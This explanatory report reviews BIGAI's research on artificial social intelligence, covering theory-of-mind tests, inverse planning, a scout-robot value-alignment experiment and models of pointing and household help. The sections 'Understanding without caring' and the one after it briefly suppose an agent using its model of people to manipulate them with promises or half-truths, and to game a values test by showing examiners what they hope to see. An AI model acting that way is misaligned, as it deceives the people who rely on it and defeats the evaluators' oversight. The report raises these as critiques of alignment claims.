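# BIGAI's research on artificial social intelligence and machine theory of mind

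## The 2022 survey and its argument for social intelligence in machines

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is a non-profit research organisation that works toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines with abilities as broad as a person's. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer-vision researcher formerly at the University of California, Los Angeles, founded it in 2020 with backing from the Chinese state. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the institute deliberately chose not to compete in building very large language models. In *About Us*, BIGAI calls its alternative "small data, big tasks", and it takes inspiration from cognitive science and developmental psychology. It wants machines that learn somewhat like a small child, who hears only a tiny fraction of the language used to train a chatbot yet can cope with a room full of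 objects and people.

In much of this work, BIGAI argues that an agent with general intelligence has to work out what the people around it perceive, believe, want and mean. Zhu and four co-authors made this case in *Artificial Social Intelligence: A Comparative and Holistic View*, a survey published in March 2023 in the 2022 issue of *CAAI Artificial Intelligence Research*. They define artificial social intelligence as a machine's ability to perceive social events, infer what others think and want, and interact with them. BIGAI has since also linked this ability to keeping powerful machines in line with human interests, a claim that needs much more defense than the claim that general intelligence requires social understanding.

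### Beliefs, false beliefs and inverse planning

The survey draws on the psychological concept of theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions to others and use these to predict how they will behave. David Premack and Guy Woodruff brought the term into use in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. It is called a "theory" because an observer cannot see another's beliefs and has to infer them.

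The classic test uses two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where she will look for it. A child who answers "in the basket" has distinguished where the marble is from where Sally believes it is, while one who answers "in the box" has only reported where it is. Sally's belief has to be false, because a child could predict where a well-informed Sally would look just by knowing where the marble is.

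Second-order theory of mind adds another layer: predicting what one person thinks or feels about another person. Suppose Sally peeks through the window and sees the marble move, and Anne does not notice her. Sally will look in the box, but Anne expects her to look in the basket. To get Anne right, the child has to represent a belief about a belief. (Researchers number these layers in different ways, so "second-order" does not mean the same thing in every paper.)

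A common way to give a machine some version of this ability is inverse planning. Ordinary planning starts from a goal and a set of beliefs and arrives at an action. Inverse planning starts from the action and asks which goals and beliefs would have made it sensible. In its simplest form it is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose a colleague reaches a fork, with the library to the right and a café to the left, and is equally likely to be going to either. People who want the library turn right 90% of the time, while people who want the café turn right 20% of the time, perhaps to run an errand on the way. If the colleague turns right, the probability that the library is the goal rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%.

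The observer infers beliefs in the same way, by weighing pairs of goal and belief. This lets the method account for mistaken beliefs, but it also means that different pairs can explain the same action. If the colleague wrongly thinks that the café has moved next door to the library, turning right is consistent with wanting coffee as well as with wanting to visit the library. The observer can't separate the two explanations from behaviour alone and has to make assumptions about what the colleague knows and how sensibly the colleague acts. If those assumptions are wrong, the answer can be wrong too.

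### The three parts of the survey

Lifeng Fan of BIGAI wrote the survey with Manjie Xu, Zhihao Cao, Yixin Zhu and Song-Chun Zhu, whose affiliations also included the Beijing Institute of Technology, Tsinghua University and Peking University. They divide social intelligence into social perception, theory of mind and social interaction, according to *Artificial Social Intelligence* (2023), Peking University's detailed summary of the paper. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) lists social reasoning and "social knowledge and memory" as usual components alongside those three.

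Social perception means seeing life, agency or purpose in what one observes. In a well-known 1944 study, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap for a door. When asked to describe it, nearly everyone told a story about characters who chase, bully and escape. The shapes have no faces or voices, so the viewers must have inferred all of this from motion. This is encouraging for engineers because a camera can record motion. Fan had already used the film as a starting point in *Learning Triadic Belief Dynamics in Nonverbal Communication from Videos*, which presents a model that tracks "five minds" in videos of two people: what each believes, what each thinks the other believes, and what the two hold in common.

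But the viewers' descriptions of the film were wrong, at least if taken literally, because the triangles wanted nothing. A machine that copies human social perception will also copy the habit of seeing minds where there are none. People apply the same habit to machines. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* notes that users may credit AI agents with social skills that the agents do not show on scientific benchmarks.

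The survey's discussion of theory of mind draws on how children acquire it. Infants follow other people's gaze. At around 14 months they start to use eye contact to check that they and someone else are looking at the same thing, and between 14 and 18 months they begin to read desires, intentions and emotions from the direction of a person's eyes. Children grasp false beliefs at three to four years, and this ability becomes stable at five to six, with second-order reasoning developing later.

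BIGAI draws ideas from this timetable and also measures its systems against it. Its showpiece is Tongtong, a virtual child in a simulated world. In *朱松纯：科技与人文深度融合，AI让生活更精彩*, Zhu (朱, 2026) put the third version of Tongtong at the level of a five- to six-year-old, the age at which, according to the survey, false-belief understanding becomes stable. This is BIGAI's own rating, and the comparison assumes that a machine picks up these skills in roughly the order that children do, which the developmental evidence does not guarantee.

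The survey argues that social skills deserve special attention, partly on the grounds that humans differ from their closest primate relatives more in social than in physical understanding. It cites a 2007 study in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to apes and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, and much better on social problems.

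Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues concluded in *Understanding and sharing intentions* (2005), another of the survey's sources, that understanding intentions "cannot be the whole story" of what sets human culture apart, because some nonhuman primates understand more about intentional action than researchers had thought. They argued that the apes lack a capacity and a motive for sharing intentions with others. The distinction between understanding another's mind and wanting to share intentions also matters for alignment, discussed later.

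### The bicycle outside the library

The third part, social interaction, covers the signals people use to coordinate: gaze, joint attention (two people attending to the same thing and aware of doing so), pointing and cooperation. Pointing is among the most demanding of these, although it looks the simplest. Tomasello, Carpenter and Liszkowski (2007) write in *A New Look at Infant Pointing* that "by itself, pointing is nothing." Someone pointing at a bicycle could mean the bicycle, its colour or its saddle, and could want the listener to admire it or fetch it. The listener works out what the person means and wants from their common ground, what the two of them know together.

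In one experiment in the same article, an adult hid a toy in one of two buckets as part of a finding game and then pointed to the right one. Infants as young as 14 months found the toy. Great apes in this kind of task usually follow the point and look at the correct bucket, but still fail to find the food because they don't understand why the human is pointing.

Fan and colleagues base their central example on the same idea. Two friends, A and B, see a bicycle parked outside a library, and A remarks on it. Both know that it belongs to C, B's boyfriend, so A is probably suggesting that they go in and find him. If B and C had just broken up, and both friends knew it, the same remark would be a suggestion to stay away.

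The example depends on each friend knowing that the other knows about the break-up. Suppose A heard about it from a third person, and B does not realise this. A means the remark as a warning, but B, who thinks A still believes the couple are together, takes it as an invitation. They misunderstand each other even though both know all the relevant facts about the bicycle and the break-up. Tomasello and colleagues make the same point with a cyclist who has been privately thinking about new tyres. When a friend points at a bicycle with exactly those tyres, the cyclist will assume that the friend means something else, since the friend has no way of knowing about the cyclist's interest in them.

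The example is a good argument against any system that interprets a remark from its words alone. It also shows the importance of social knowledge and memory, a component that has no heading of its own in the survey's three-part scheme. A machine that read gestures well would still miss A's meaning if it didn't remember who was going out with whom. The example is weaker as an argument for any particular way of building the machine, because a language model trained on thousands of stories about break-ups might guess A's meaning without a real theory of mind.

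Researchers now disagree about whether language models have a theory of mind. *大语言模型的人工心理理论* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese review of the subject, finds that the models perform much like people on theory-of-mind tasks but use essentially different internal processes. *Evaluating and Modeling Social Intelligence* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from BIGAI itself, placed GPT models at the lowest level of its own scale, far below people.

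### What Fan and colleagues recommend

Fan and colleagues think the best approach is to imitate, faithfully and systematically, how humans interact with each other and their surroundings. They therefore recommend that researchers work holistically, because improving one component often does little for the whole, as with a machine that can read gestures but has a poor memory. They also recommend building open, interactive environments, where a machine can act and find out how others respond, which it cannot do with a fixed collection of recordings. Models should learn as people do: continuously over a lifetime, across many tasks at once, from one or a few examples, and by getting better at learning itself. Researchers should also consider giving models human-like biases, presumably meaning built-in leanings toward some explanations over others. Finally, Fan and colleagues want artificial social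 intelligence to become its own research field, with its own datasets, evaluation methods and models.

This is a sensible programme, but the support for it is mostly an analogy with people, who acquire social intelligence through varied interaction in childhood. That shows that this route exists, but leaves open whether a machine could develop social intelligence another way. GPT-4 was trained mainly on text and often passes the usual tests, which is at least some evidence for other routes, however one describes its internal workings.

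BIGAI has kept to its approach and broadened it. Zhu told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 that social intelligence is the last barrier on the way to AGI, according to 肖's (2026) report for the news site Guangming Online, *WAIC 2026｜朱松纯：通用智能，必须先回答“何以为人”*. By then he was using the term for division of roles, organisations and institutional constraints, as well as for interactions like the one between two friends outside a library. His team has built a simulator of whole city districts, with anonymised data on about a million residents. In *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*, an introduction to a feature on this work, Peking University's AI institute in Wuhan (北京大学武汉人工智能研究院, 2025) calls Tongtong's growth proof that AI can develop social abilities such as negotiation and judgement. The institute is describing its own product and offers no measurements at that point.

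### From social intelligence to alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act as people intend, including in situations that they did not foresee. BIGAI's case that social intelligence helps with it comes down to three premises:

1. People cannot specify in advance everything they want from a machine.
2. A machine that models minds can infer what they want.
3. A machine with suitable values of its own will act on what it infers.

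The arrangement and the first premise are both reconstructions. The premise does not come from a statement of Zhu's, but his argument needs it, and it fits his description of AGI. In the July 2026 speech he asked for agents that break out of preset tasks and generate their own goals, and nobody could write a complete list of instructions for such an agent.

The second premise is better documented. According to Peking University's summary, a well-developed theory of mind lets agents interpret and predict the intentions of others and so cooperate better with them. The same page gives the example of a robot experiment, which Zhu co-authored in 2022, in which robots used a user's feedback to estimate what the user cared about. But inferring a few preferences within one task is much more limited than inferring what people want in general. As with the colleague at the fork, the same behaviour always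 fits more than one combination of wishes and beliefs.

Zhu has stated most of the third premise himself, and repeatedly. The fullest version in English is "AI gets a mind of its own", a feature that appeared in *Science* on 28 March 2025. BIGAI and Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence supported the article, according to a line at the end of the Chinese text in BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*, so it is best read as BIGAI's own account of itself. There Zhu describes an agent by three things. C is its cognitive architecture, the machinery for thinking and deciding. U is a set of functions for its ability to understand its environment and interact with it. V is a hierarchy of internal "value functions" that supply its motivation. (The robot experiment uses "value function" more narrowly, for the weights on four task goals.)

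Zhu's 2026 statements go further in the same direction. In June he wrote that an internal value system drives Tongtong's behaviour, whereas other systems merely fit data. In July he said that intelligence itself is subjective and arises from within, according to the written version of his conference speech on the portal NetEase (网易, *朱松纯两万字演讲*, 2026). In 肖's report of the speech, he describes true AGI as an agent whose internal values drive all its behaviour and whose behaviour conforms to human ethics.

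That last definition assumes what needs to be shown. If conformity to human ethics is part of what "true AGI" means, then true AGI is safe by definition. A capable machine with bad values would not count as true AGI, but it would be just as dangerous.

### Understanding without caring

Suppose the first two premises hold. The obvious worry is that understanding a person and caring about that person are different things. One can picture an agent that scores each possible action as

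w × (what the person wants, as the agent estimates it) + (1 − w) × (what the agent itself wants)

Better theory of mind makes the estimate more accurate but doesn't change w. Even if w is zero, the estimate is very useful to the agent whenever its own aims depend on what the person does, because the agent can then predict which promise or half-truth will influence them. This toy formula is not BIGAI's, but Zhu's framework also separates understanding, which belongs to U, from motivation, which belongs to V. Improving U therefore does not necessarily improve V.

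Research in psychology supports the same conclusion. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, who introduced the false-belief test in 1983, were studying how young children understand deception, as their paper's title says. Deceiving someone means deliberately giving them a false belief, which is hard to do reliably without being able to represent that belief. Tomasello and colleagues describe a milder case. A dinner guest who thinks it rude to ask for more wine puts the empty glass where the host will notice it, hoping the host will refill it without realising that the guest planned this. They regard such "hidden authorship" as a sign of an especially deep understanding of communication. In their account, human cooperation depends on motives, such as helpfulness, as well as skills. A programme that adopts the skills from this literature also needs a source for the motives.

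Some researchers doubt that human-likeness is a good goal for AI. In a 2022 commentary in *Science Robotics*, Tom Ziemke and Sam Thellman asked whether we really want AI to be human-like, and suggested that it may be wiser to make robots less so. They were commenting on another group's study of robots whose behaviour varies as a person's does, not on BIGAI's work, but Fan and colleagues cite the piece in their survey. The question is relevant to the survey because people will trust a machine that seems to understand them, whether or not that trust is deserved.

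BIGAI's writings contain two replies. The first, in the 2025 feature, concedes that AGI may act against humanity's interests, because its behaviour is human-like and not all humans are benevolent. As a remedy, the article suggests that the agent's architecture "may be able to incorporate a mutual theory of mind", which it equates with the golden rule. But agents can have a mutual theory of mind without following the golden rule. Two poker players, for example, each model what the other believes about their cards and use this to win the other's money.

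The golden rule is a norm that someone has to add, and the English and Chinese versions of the article add different forms of it. The English version uses "do unto others as you would have them do unto you", while the Chinese uses the Confucian rule against doing to others what you do not want done to yourself, which only forbids. Both forms base how an agent should treat others on what the agent itself wants. That works tolerably between people because they mostly mind the same things. An agent that does not mind losing its memory or being switched off would learn very little from either form about how to treat a person.

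The second reply is more practical. At a 2023 panel, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, asked how humans could keep AGI agents in check. Zhu answered that developers can loosen an agent's "capability and value space" step by step as the agent proves safe and controllable. He compared this to confining robots to a cage before extending their permissions, and to letting autonomous vehicles drive on specific roads, as they already do. He added that people will be better able to control agents if they can explicitly represent and understand the agents' cognitive architecture.

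This is a reasonable plan, but it depends on knowing when to open the cage and very little on social intelligence. BIGAI could judge that with its Tong test, which examines an agent's values as well as its abilities, for instance through its response to a baby crying on the floor. However, an agent with a good theory of mind can model its examiners and work out that they hope to see it comfort the baby. The better the agent is at the skill the survey recommends, the less its behaviour in the test reveals about its values. Zhu's remark about explicit architectures is more promising, because examiners who could read V directly would not have to guess it from behaviour. In July 2026, however, he listed talk of an AI threat among three misconceptions that he said had misled the industry, calling it "Oppenheimer-style marketing" aimed at investors. Some of it may well be marketing, but the motives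 of the people who raise the worry do not explain how V gets its content.

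## An experiment in which robots learn a user's values and explain themselves

The robot experiment that Peking University cites alongside the 2022 survey tests the second premise, that a machine that models minds can infer what people want. For *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (2022), Yuan, Gao and colleagues had students command a team of robots that did not know their mission and had to work it out from the students' reactions.

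Zhu set the direction of the research and is the paper's last author, but the work is only partly BIGAI's. Most of the money came from DARPA, the US military's research agency, through a programme on AI systems that explain themselves. The team did most of the research at the University of California's Los Angeles and San Diego campuses. They did some of the analysis and writing after Zhu and two co-authors had joined Peking University and BIGAI.

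### The Scout Exploration Game

Three simulated scout robots have to find a safe path across a map of 20 by 20 tiles, from a base in one corner to a destination in the opposite one. They can't see what a tile holds until one of them gets close. On the way they can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices that may be bombs, exploring tiles and collecting resources (gold bricks).

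These goals compete, and a value function weights them with four percentages that add up to 100. If time has most of the weight, for example, the scouts should walk past gold that is out of their way. Only the human commander sees the percentages, but the commander can't move the scouts and can see the map only through them, so the commander and the scouts need each other.

In each round, each of the three scouts proposes a route, and the commander accepts or rejects it. A scout whose route is accepted follows it as far as it can. A scout whose route is rejected updates its estimate of the weights, makes a new plan and carries it out without asking again. If it had to ask again, the commander could control the scouts directly by rejecting routes until the right one came up, and the scouts would never need to learn anything.

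The scouts always propose the plan they currently think is best. A proposal they were less sure about would usually teach them more, but Yuan and colleagues worried that it would make the scouts look unreliable. Proposing their best guess also lets the commander see what the scouts have got wrong. For example, if the suspicious devices matter a lot but all three routes avoid them, the scouts have evidently misunderstood the mission.

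Bidirectional value alignment means closing two gaps:

- between the true weights and the scouts' estimate of them
- between the scouts' estimate and what the commander thinks that estimate is

The second gap matters because a commander who misunderstands the scouts' priorities will give them the wrong corrections. For example, the scouts may have learned to prioritize devices while the commander still believes they prioritize gold. But closing this gap alone achieves little, since the commander would know exactly how mistaken the scouts are without having corrected them.

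### Learning from a yes or a no

The scouts interpret each answer in two steps, which Yuan and colleagues call level-1 and level-2 theory of mind. At level 1, a scout infers the user's values from what the user accepts and rejects. At level 2, it also takes into account that the user has a model of the scouts and is trying to teach them.

The level-1 update assumes that people tend to accept plans that serve their values. Let θ be the scouts' current estimate of the four weights. Let f_with be the expected results, goal by goal, of team plans that include a proposal, and f_without the results of plans that leave it out. The chance that the user accepts is then

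P(accept) = exp(β₁ θ·f_with) / [exp(β₁ θ·f_with) + exp(β₁ θ·f_without)]

The constant β₁ says how reliably the user picks the better option. At zero the user answers at random. After an answer, the scouts shift the weights in the direction that makes this answer more likely:

g = β₁ (f_chosen − f_expected)

θ_new = θ + η g

Here f_chosen is f_with if the answer is yes and f_without if it is no, f_expected is the average of the two, weighted by the predicted chance of each answer, and η is the learning rate (step size). With three proposals, g is the sum over all three. A final correction keeps the weights positive and summing to 1.

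The level-2 update adds the pragmatic meaning of the answer, which is what it conveys because the user chose it over the alternatives. Yuan and colleagues give the example of someone who likes "warm" coffee. The listener concludes that this person doesn't want it hot, because otherwise the person would have said so. In the game, the scouts work out where each possible set of answers m would have moved their estimate, and assume that the user prefers answers that bring it close to the true weights θ*:

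q(m) ∝ exp(−β₂ ‖θ + η g(m) − θ*‖²)

θ_new = θ + η g + 2β₂η² (g − E_q[g])

E_q[g] is the average shift over all the answers the user could have given, and β₂ says how consistently the user teaches.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the weights for time, devices, exploration and resources, in that order, each start at 0.25. A scout proposes a route that investigates a device, with features (0, 1, 0, 0). The alternative saves time, with features (1, 0, 0, 0). The learning rate is 0.2 and both constants are 1.

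1. Both options score 0.25, so the scouts expect a yes half of the time, and the expected features are (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0).
2. The user accepts. The shift g is (0, 1, 0, 0) − (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0).
3. Level 1 multiplies this by 0.2 and arrives at weights of (0.15, 0.35, 0.25, 0.25).
4. For level 2, the scouts use that result as a stand-in for the true weights, which they don't know. A no would have taken them to (0.35, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25), at a squared distance of 0.08. They therefore put the chance that a teacher would say yes at about 52%, and the average shift is about (−0.02, 0.02, 0, 0).
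5. The extra step is 2 × 0.2² × (−0.48, 0.48, 0, 0), or about (−0.038, 0.038, 0, 0). The final weights are about (0.112, 0.388, 0.25, 0.25).

In a case this simple, level 2 only moves the estimate further in the same direction, and level 1 with a learning rate of about 0.28 would have given the same result. With three proposals and eight possible sets of answers, however, the extra step can give some answers more influence than others. The stand-in in step 4 is a weakness because the scouts treat their own first guess as the truth the user was steering them toward, so if the user clicked "accept" by mistake, level 2 makes the error larger.

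### What the students and the scouts learned

Yuan and colleagues recruited psychology students and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group saw only the proposed routes. The second also got a brief explanation of each route's main benefit, such as being among the fastest the scouts had considered. The third got full explanations, which added what the scouts were willing to give up and how their estimate of the weights was changing. The scouts used the same learning method in all three groups. The analysis covered 135 students, 45 in each group.

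The main measure was a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the scouts' estimates and the true values, based on how each ranked the four goals. It is 1 if the orders match and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. Leaving ties aside, these figures correspond to putting about 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs of goals in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

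| | No explanation | Brief | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of scouts' estimates with true values | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Point at which users' estimates of the scouts settled | no improvement | 75% of the game | 50% of the game |
| Average playing time | 20.8 min | 22.5 min | 32.3 min |

The scouts' estimates settled quickly, after 25% of the game, but well short of a perfect match. The measure also considers only the order of the goals, so scouts that ranked them correctly could still be far off about how much more one goal matters than another.

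The explanations clearly helped. The scouts learned in the same way in every group, so the difference must come from the students, who presumably gave more useful answers when they knew what a route was for. Full explanations helped students understand the scouts' values better than brief ones did, but they didn't significantly improve what the scouts learned (the difference was between 0.4 and 0.5), and the game took about ten minutes longer. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the students may have been too busy to use the extra detail, or that choosing among eight sets of answers doesn't require much of it.

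Without explanations, students understood the scouts' values no better at the end of the game than at the beginning, even after watching the scouts make choices for about fifteen rounds. This counts against the idea that people and machines will come to understand each other just by working together.

After removing students who failed attention checks, the team had 148 left. It then dropped 13 more as outliers because their alignment scores were unusually high or low at some point in the game, leaving 135. This is a problem because those scores are the result the study set out to measure. Seven of the 13 came from the full-explanation group, four from the group without explanations and two from the brief-explanation group. The main differences are large enough that they would probably remain if these students were included, but the reported averages describe a less varied group than the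 one that played.

The researchers also assigned the students' values. They wrote seven value functions, four of them with a single dominant goal, and gave each student one at random. So the scouts learned assigned instructions that exactly fitted their own list of four goals, and they could not have discovered a fifth. If a commander had cared about keeping the scouts undamaged, they could only have interpreted this as more or less interest in time, devices, exploration or gold. In BIGAI's *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI*, Luyao Yuan calls the work a first step because the alignment takes place within a single task.

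### Trust and performance

Yuan and colleagues asked students how confident they were in the scouts and how likely they thought a harmful outcome was, and found no significant difference between the groups. They left the effect of alignment on task performance to future work. Peking University's summary says the findings show that the method makes collaboration more efficient and fosters trust, but the paper supports neither claim.

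The researchers offer a plausible reason for the result on trust. The scouts were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake and always reached the destination in the end, so students had little cause to distrust them, with or without explanations.

A later experiment fits this. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), 24 students searched 40 sites for threats while a system advised them at each site whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot protected the searcher's health but took more time. In earlier simulations, a mismatch between the system's values and the person's reduced trust only when the risk was high. The risk in the experiment was high, with threats at 23 of the 40 sites, and alignment did affect trust, which averaged 0.65 out of 1 when the system learned and adopted the student's priorities and 0.42 when it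 did not learn them at all.

Bhat and colleagues also included a system that learned the student's priorities and used them to predict what the student would do, but kept pursuing its own. Average trust in it was 0.45, hardly more than in the system that learned nothing. In this very small experiment, the students' trust depended more on whether a system acted on their priorities than on whether it learned them. The scouts' designers programmed them to act on whatever weights they infer, so *w* in the toy formula from the previous section is 1 by construction. The scout experiment can therefore support the premise that machines can infer what people want, but not that they will act on it.

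Even in the high-risk experiment, objective performance did not differ significantly between the three systems. Bhat and colleagues think the students had enough information to decide well regardless of the advice. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), by the same team, reports that adapting to the individual did not seem to improve trust or performance when the robot started with a good general idea of what people want. In simple tasks, a decent default may provide much of the benefit.

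### Do users really teach?

The level-2 update assumes a cooperative user who picks answers for their teaching value. Every group in the scout experiment played with the same update, so the results don't show whether level 2 contributed anything. Testing this would have required another group whose scouts used level 1 alone.

The algorithm it builds on provides some evidence. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) asked people to choose the most helpful of ten arrows to teach a program which tiles on a small map were good or bad. A learner that considered why the teacher had chosen an arrow did significantly better, on every map, than one that used only the arrow itself. The advantage disappeared when the arrows were chosen at random, probably because the learner inferred reasons for choices that had none.

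Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give a reason to be cautious about having robots assume that their users are teaching. They compare a literal robot, which assumes that people simply act on their goals, with a pedagogic one, which assumes that people are teaching. They prove that when person and robot share the same payoff, a literal robot with a teaching person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. By definition, a person who starts to teach a literal robot does no worse than before. The literal robot is also by definition the best partner for a literal person, so replacing it with a pedagogic one can't improve the result.

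They then tested both robots on demonstrations from 60 people. The literal robot inferred the goal at least as accurately as the other one, even when people had been told that a learner would see their demonstration, although the difference in that condition was not significant. One reason is that the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people who were supposed to be teaching.

The two human experiments are compatible, because people who have to pick the most helpful of ten arrows are almost by definition teaching, while people who demonstrate a route may just be walking it. The students in the scout game were in between. They knew that the scouts were learning, but a student who judged routes only by whether they fitted the assigned weights was being literal, and level 1 would have been the safer assumption for that student.

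### Inverse reinforcement learning and the Wuhan paper

The standard way for a robot to learn what people want is inverse reinforcement learning. It works like inverse planning, but it uses recorded behaviour to infer a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. The reward is often a weighted sum of listed features, like the scouts' value function.

Yuan and colleagues stress that their scouts learn during the task from a few yes-or-no answers, whereas inverse reinforcement learning relies on demonstrations that experts recorded beforehand. This is an advantage where demonstrations are expensive or dangerous to collect. But researchers had already made inverse reinforcement learning interactive. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from 2016, treats the problem as a game in which a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows. The work by Yuan and colleagues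 is new mainly in that the scouts explain their current estimate and the experiment measures whether the user understands it.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a more recent robot that also explains itself. If someone carries a coffee cup past a laptop at varying distances, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was concentrating on keeping the cup upright. It therefore looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, names the one it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, this improved what the robot learned, though it didn't make the task feel easier and people didn't prefer it. Much of the gain came from knowing which feature people had been attending to, so that the robot could give the new demonstrations more weight for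 that feature. Telling users what the robot doesn't know may be more useful to them than telling them what it believes, as the scouts do.

Another assumption is that the user knows what the robot currently believes, which they need to know to teach it well. The level-2 formula relies on this because it has the user choose answers by where each answer would move the scouts' present estimate. This was plainly unrealistic for the students without explanations, whose picture of the scouts never improved. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Wuhan University of Technology with no BIGAI authors, instead has the person estimate the robot's belief from what it does.

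They use a particle filter, which keeps 100 guesses about the robot's belief. After each round, the filter updates every guess the way the robot would update its belief, gives more weight to the guesses that best predict the robot's next action, and draws a new set of 100 in proportion to those weights. The simulated person then chooses actions that would teach a robot with that belief. In two small simulated tasks, choosing recipe ingredients and moving around a grid, the robot learned the person's true preferences more accurately than it did with three earlier methods.

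The paper also separates the two gaps more clearly than the scout experiment could, by showing that a user can know exactly what a robot believes while the robot is still wrong about the user's values. Li and colleagues varied how consistently the simulated person chose the best action. When the person acted almost at random, the robot never converged. The most consistent person was the quickest to agree with the robot about what it believed, after about 80 steps, but the robot learned that person's values less accurately than those of a somewhat less consistent person. Li and colleagues infer that highly rational people are worse at producing actions that teach the robot.

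All the people in these tests were simulated, and the improvement is in their part of the interaction. When the robot makes its own decisions, it still assumes that the person knows its belief, on the grounds that the person's estimate of it will eventually be correct. Real users won't keep track of 100 weighted guesses, and nobody has yet shown that their rougher impressions are good enough for this kind of teaching.

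## Models of pointing, household help and personal preferences

People at home are usually less explicit than the scouts' commanders, who answered a definite question with a yes or a no. Someone might point at something, struggle with a door or put a cup back where they like it, and anyone who wants to help has to work out what that person wants. Three projects, from BIGAI or with ties to it, tried to build machines that can do this.

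### Why would anyone bother to point?

Pointing shows which thing the sender means but not what the receiver should do about it. *What Is the Point? A Theory of Mind Model of Relevance* (2022), by Kaiwen Jiang and Tao Gao of UCLA with colleagues including Yixin Zhu, a co-author of the 2022 survey, proposes that the receiver works this out by assuming that the sender is trying to be as helpful as possible. The receiver then infers what would have made the gesture worth making, which is inverse planning applied to communication.

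Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A walker is about to cross a footbridge when a friend points at a plank. Either the plank is rotten, which the walker thinks is 20% likely, or it has a pretty carving on it. Pointing costs the friend 2 units of effort. A warning is worth 5 units and a carving is worth nothing. Suppose the friend points with probability 1 / (1 + exp(cost − benefit)). Then:

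- P(point | rotten) = 1 / (1 + exp(−3)) ≈ 0.953
- P(point | carving) = 1 / (1 + exp(2)) ≈ 0.119
- P(rotten | point) = (0.2 × 0.953) / (0.2 × 0.953 + 0.8 × 0.119) ≈ 0.67

The gesture looks the same whether the plank is rotten or sound, but it raises the probability of rot from 20% to 67%. If the walker is already stepping over the plank, a warning would gain nothing, so the friend is equally unlikely to point in either case and the probability stays at 20%. The gesture's meaning therefore depends on what the friend thinks the walker doesn't know.

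There is some evidence that people choose their gestures for the receiver's benefit from an early age. In *Infants Produce Optimally Informative Points to Satisfy the Epistemic Needs of Their Communicative Partner*, Tauzin, Call and Gergely (2024) asked 18-month-olds to point at an object they wanted. When another object stood in front of it, the infants changed how they pointed so that the adult wouldn't pick the wrong one.

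In the 2022 work, an artificial agent performed significantly better when it interpreted signals in this way, according to *A relevance model of human sparse communication in cooperation* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). This follow-up with human participants, from UCLA and Michigan State University, mainly studies the sender. A player crosses a 5-by-5 grid with three invisible monsters on it. The player loses 1 point for each step and 100 for each monster encountered, and earns 100 for reaching the goal. A helper who can see the monsters may point to just one of them before the player sets off.

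The model helper predicts what the player will do given the player's belief (b_P), but judges the result by its own, better-informed belief (b_H):

V(b_P | b_H) = Σ P(action | b_P) × Q(b_H, action)

Q is the expected score of an action, and the sum is over all the actions the player might take. The relevance of pointing to a monster is how much doing so raises V. If the player is equally likely to take either of two short routes and a monster is on one of them, pointing to it saves about 50 points on average, but pointing to a monster in a corner that no sensible route passes through saves none. The helper is more likely to point to monsters with higher relevance.

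Jiang and colleagues first had 20 students play the helper. On maps where one monster was highly relevant (worth more than 40 points), the students pointed to it 81% of the time. On some maps, every short path through one monster led to another, so a player warned only about the first would probably still run into the second. The students pointed to the more useful monster in 80% of these trials. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, did so in only 25%, although it described its strategy in much the same words as the students.

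Another 20 students played with the computer as their helper. They scored 54.6 points on average when it used the relevance model and 42.9 when it always pointed to the monster nearest the start. They rated the relevance model only slightly more helpful, at 5.6 against 5.1 on a nine-point scale.

The nearest-monster rule is a weak competitor, though. One student reported finding all the shortest paths and pointing to the monster that blocked the most of them. That rule would probably do well on these maps too, and it requires the helper to know only that the player can't see the monsters. The game also removes the ambiguity that makes pointing interesting, because a point always means "there is a monster here". The students' choices support the claim that senders look for what is relevant, but they provide much less evidence about how receivers decide between a rotten plank and a carving.

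### A robot that tries not to help too much

Help can also be unwelcome. In *Smart Help*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) set out to build a household robot that helps elderly, disabled or very young people only where they would otherwise get stuck. Lifeng Fan of BIGAI, the survey's first author, led the work, with co-authors from Tsinghua University, Peking University and UCLA.

The "person" is a program, not a human participant, and it plans how to make breakfast, make coffee or tidy up in a simulated kitchen. Six numbers describe its abilities: how high it can reach, how much it can lift, and how well it can open, close, switch on and switch off things. In each run it has at most one limitation. For example, it might carry a potato to the microwave and then fail to open the door.

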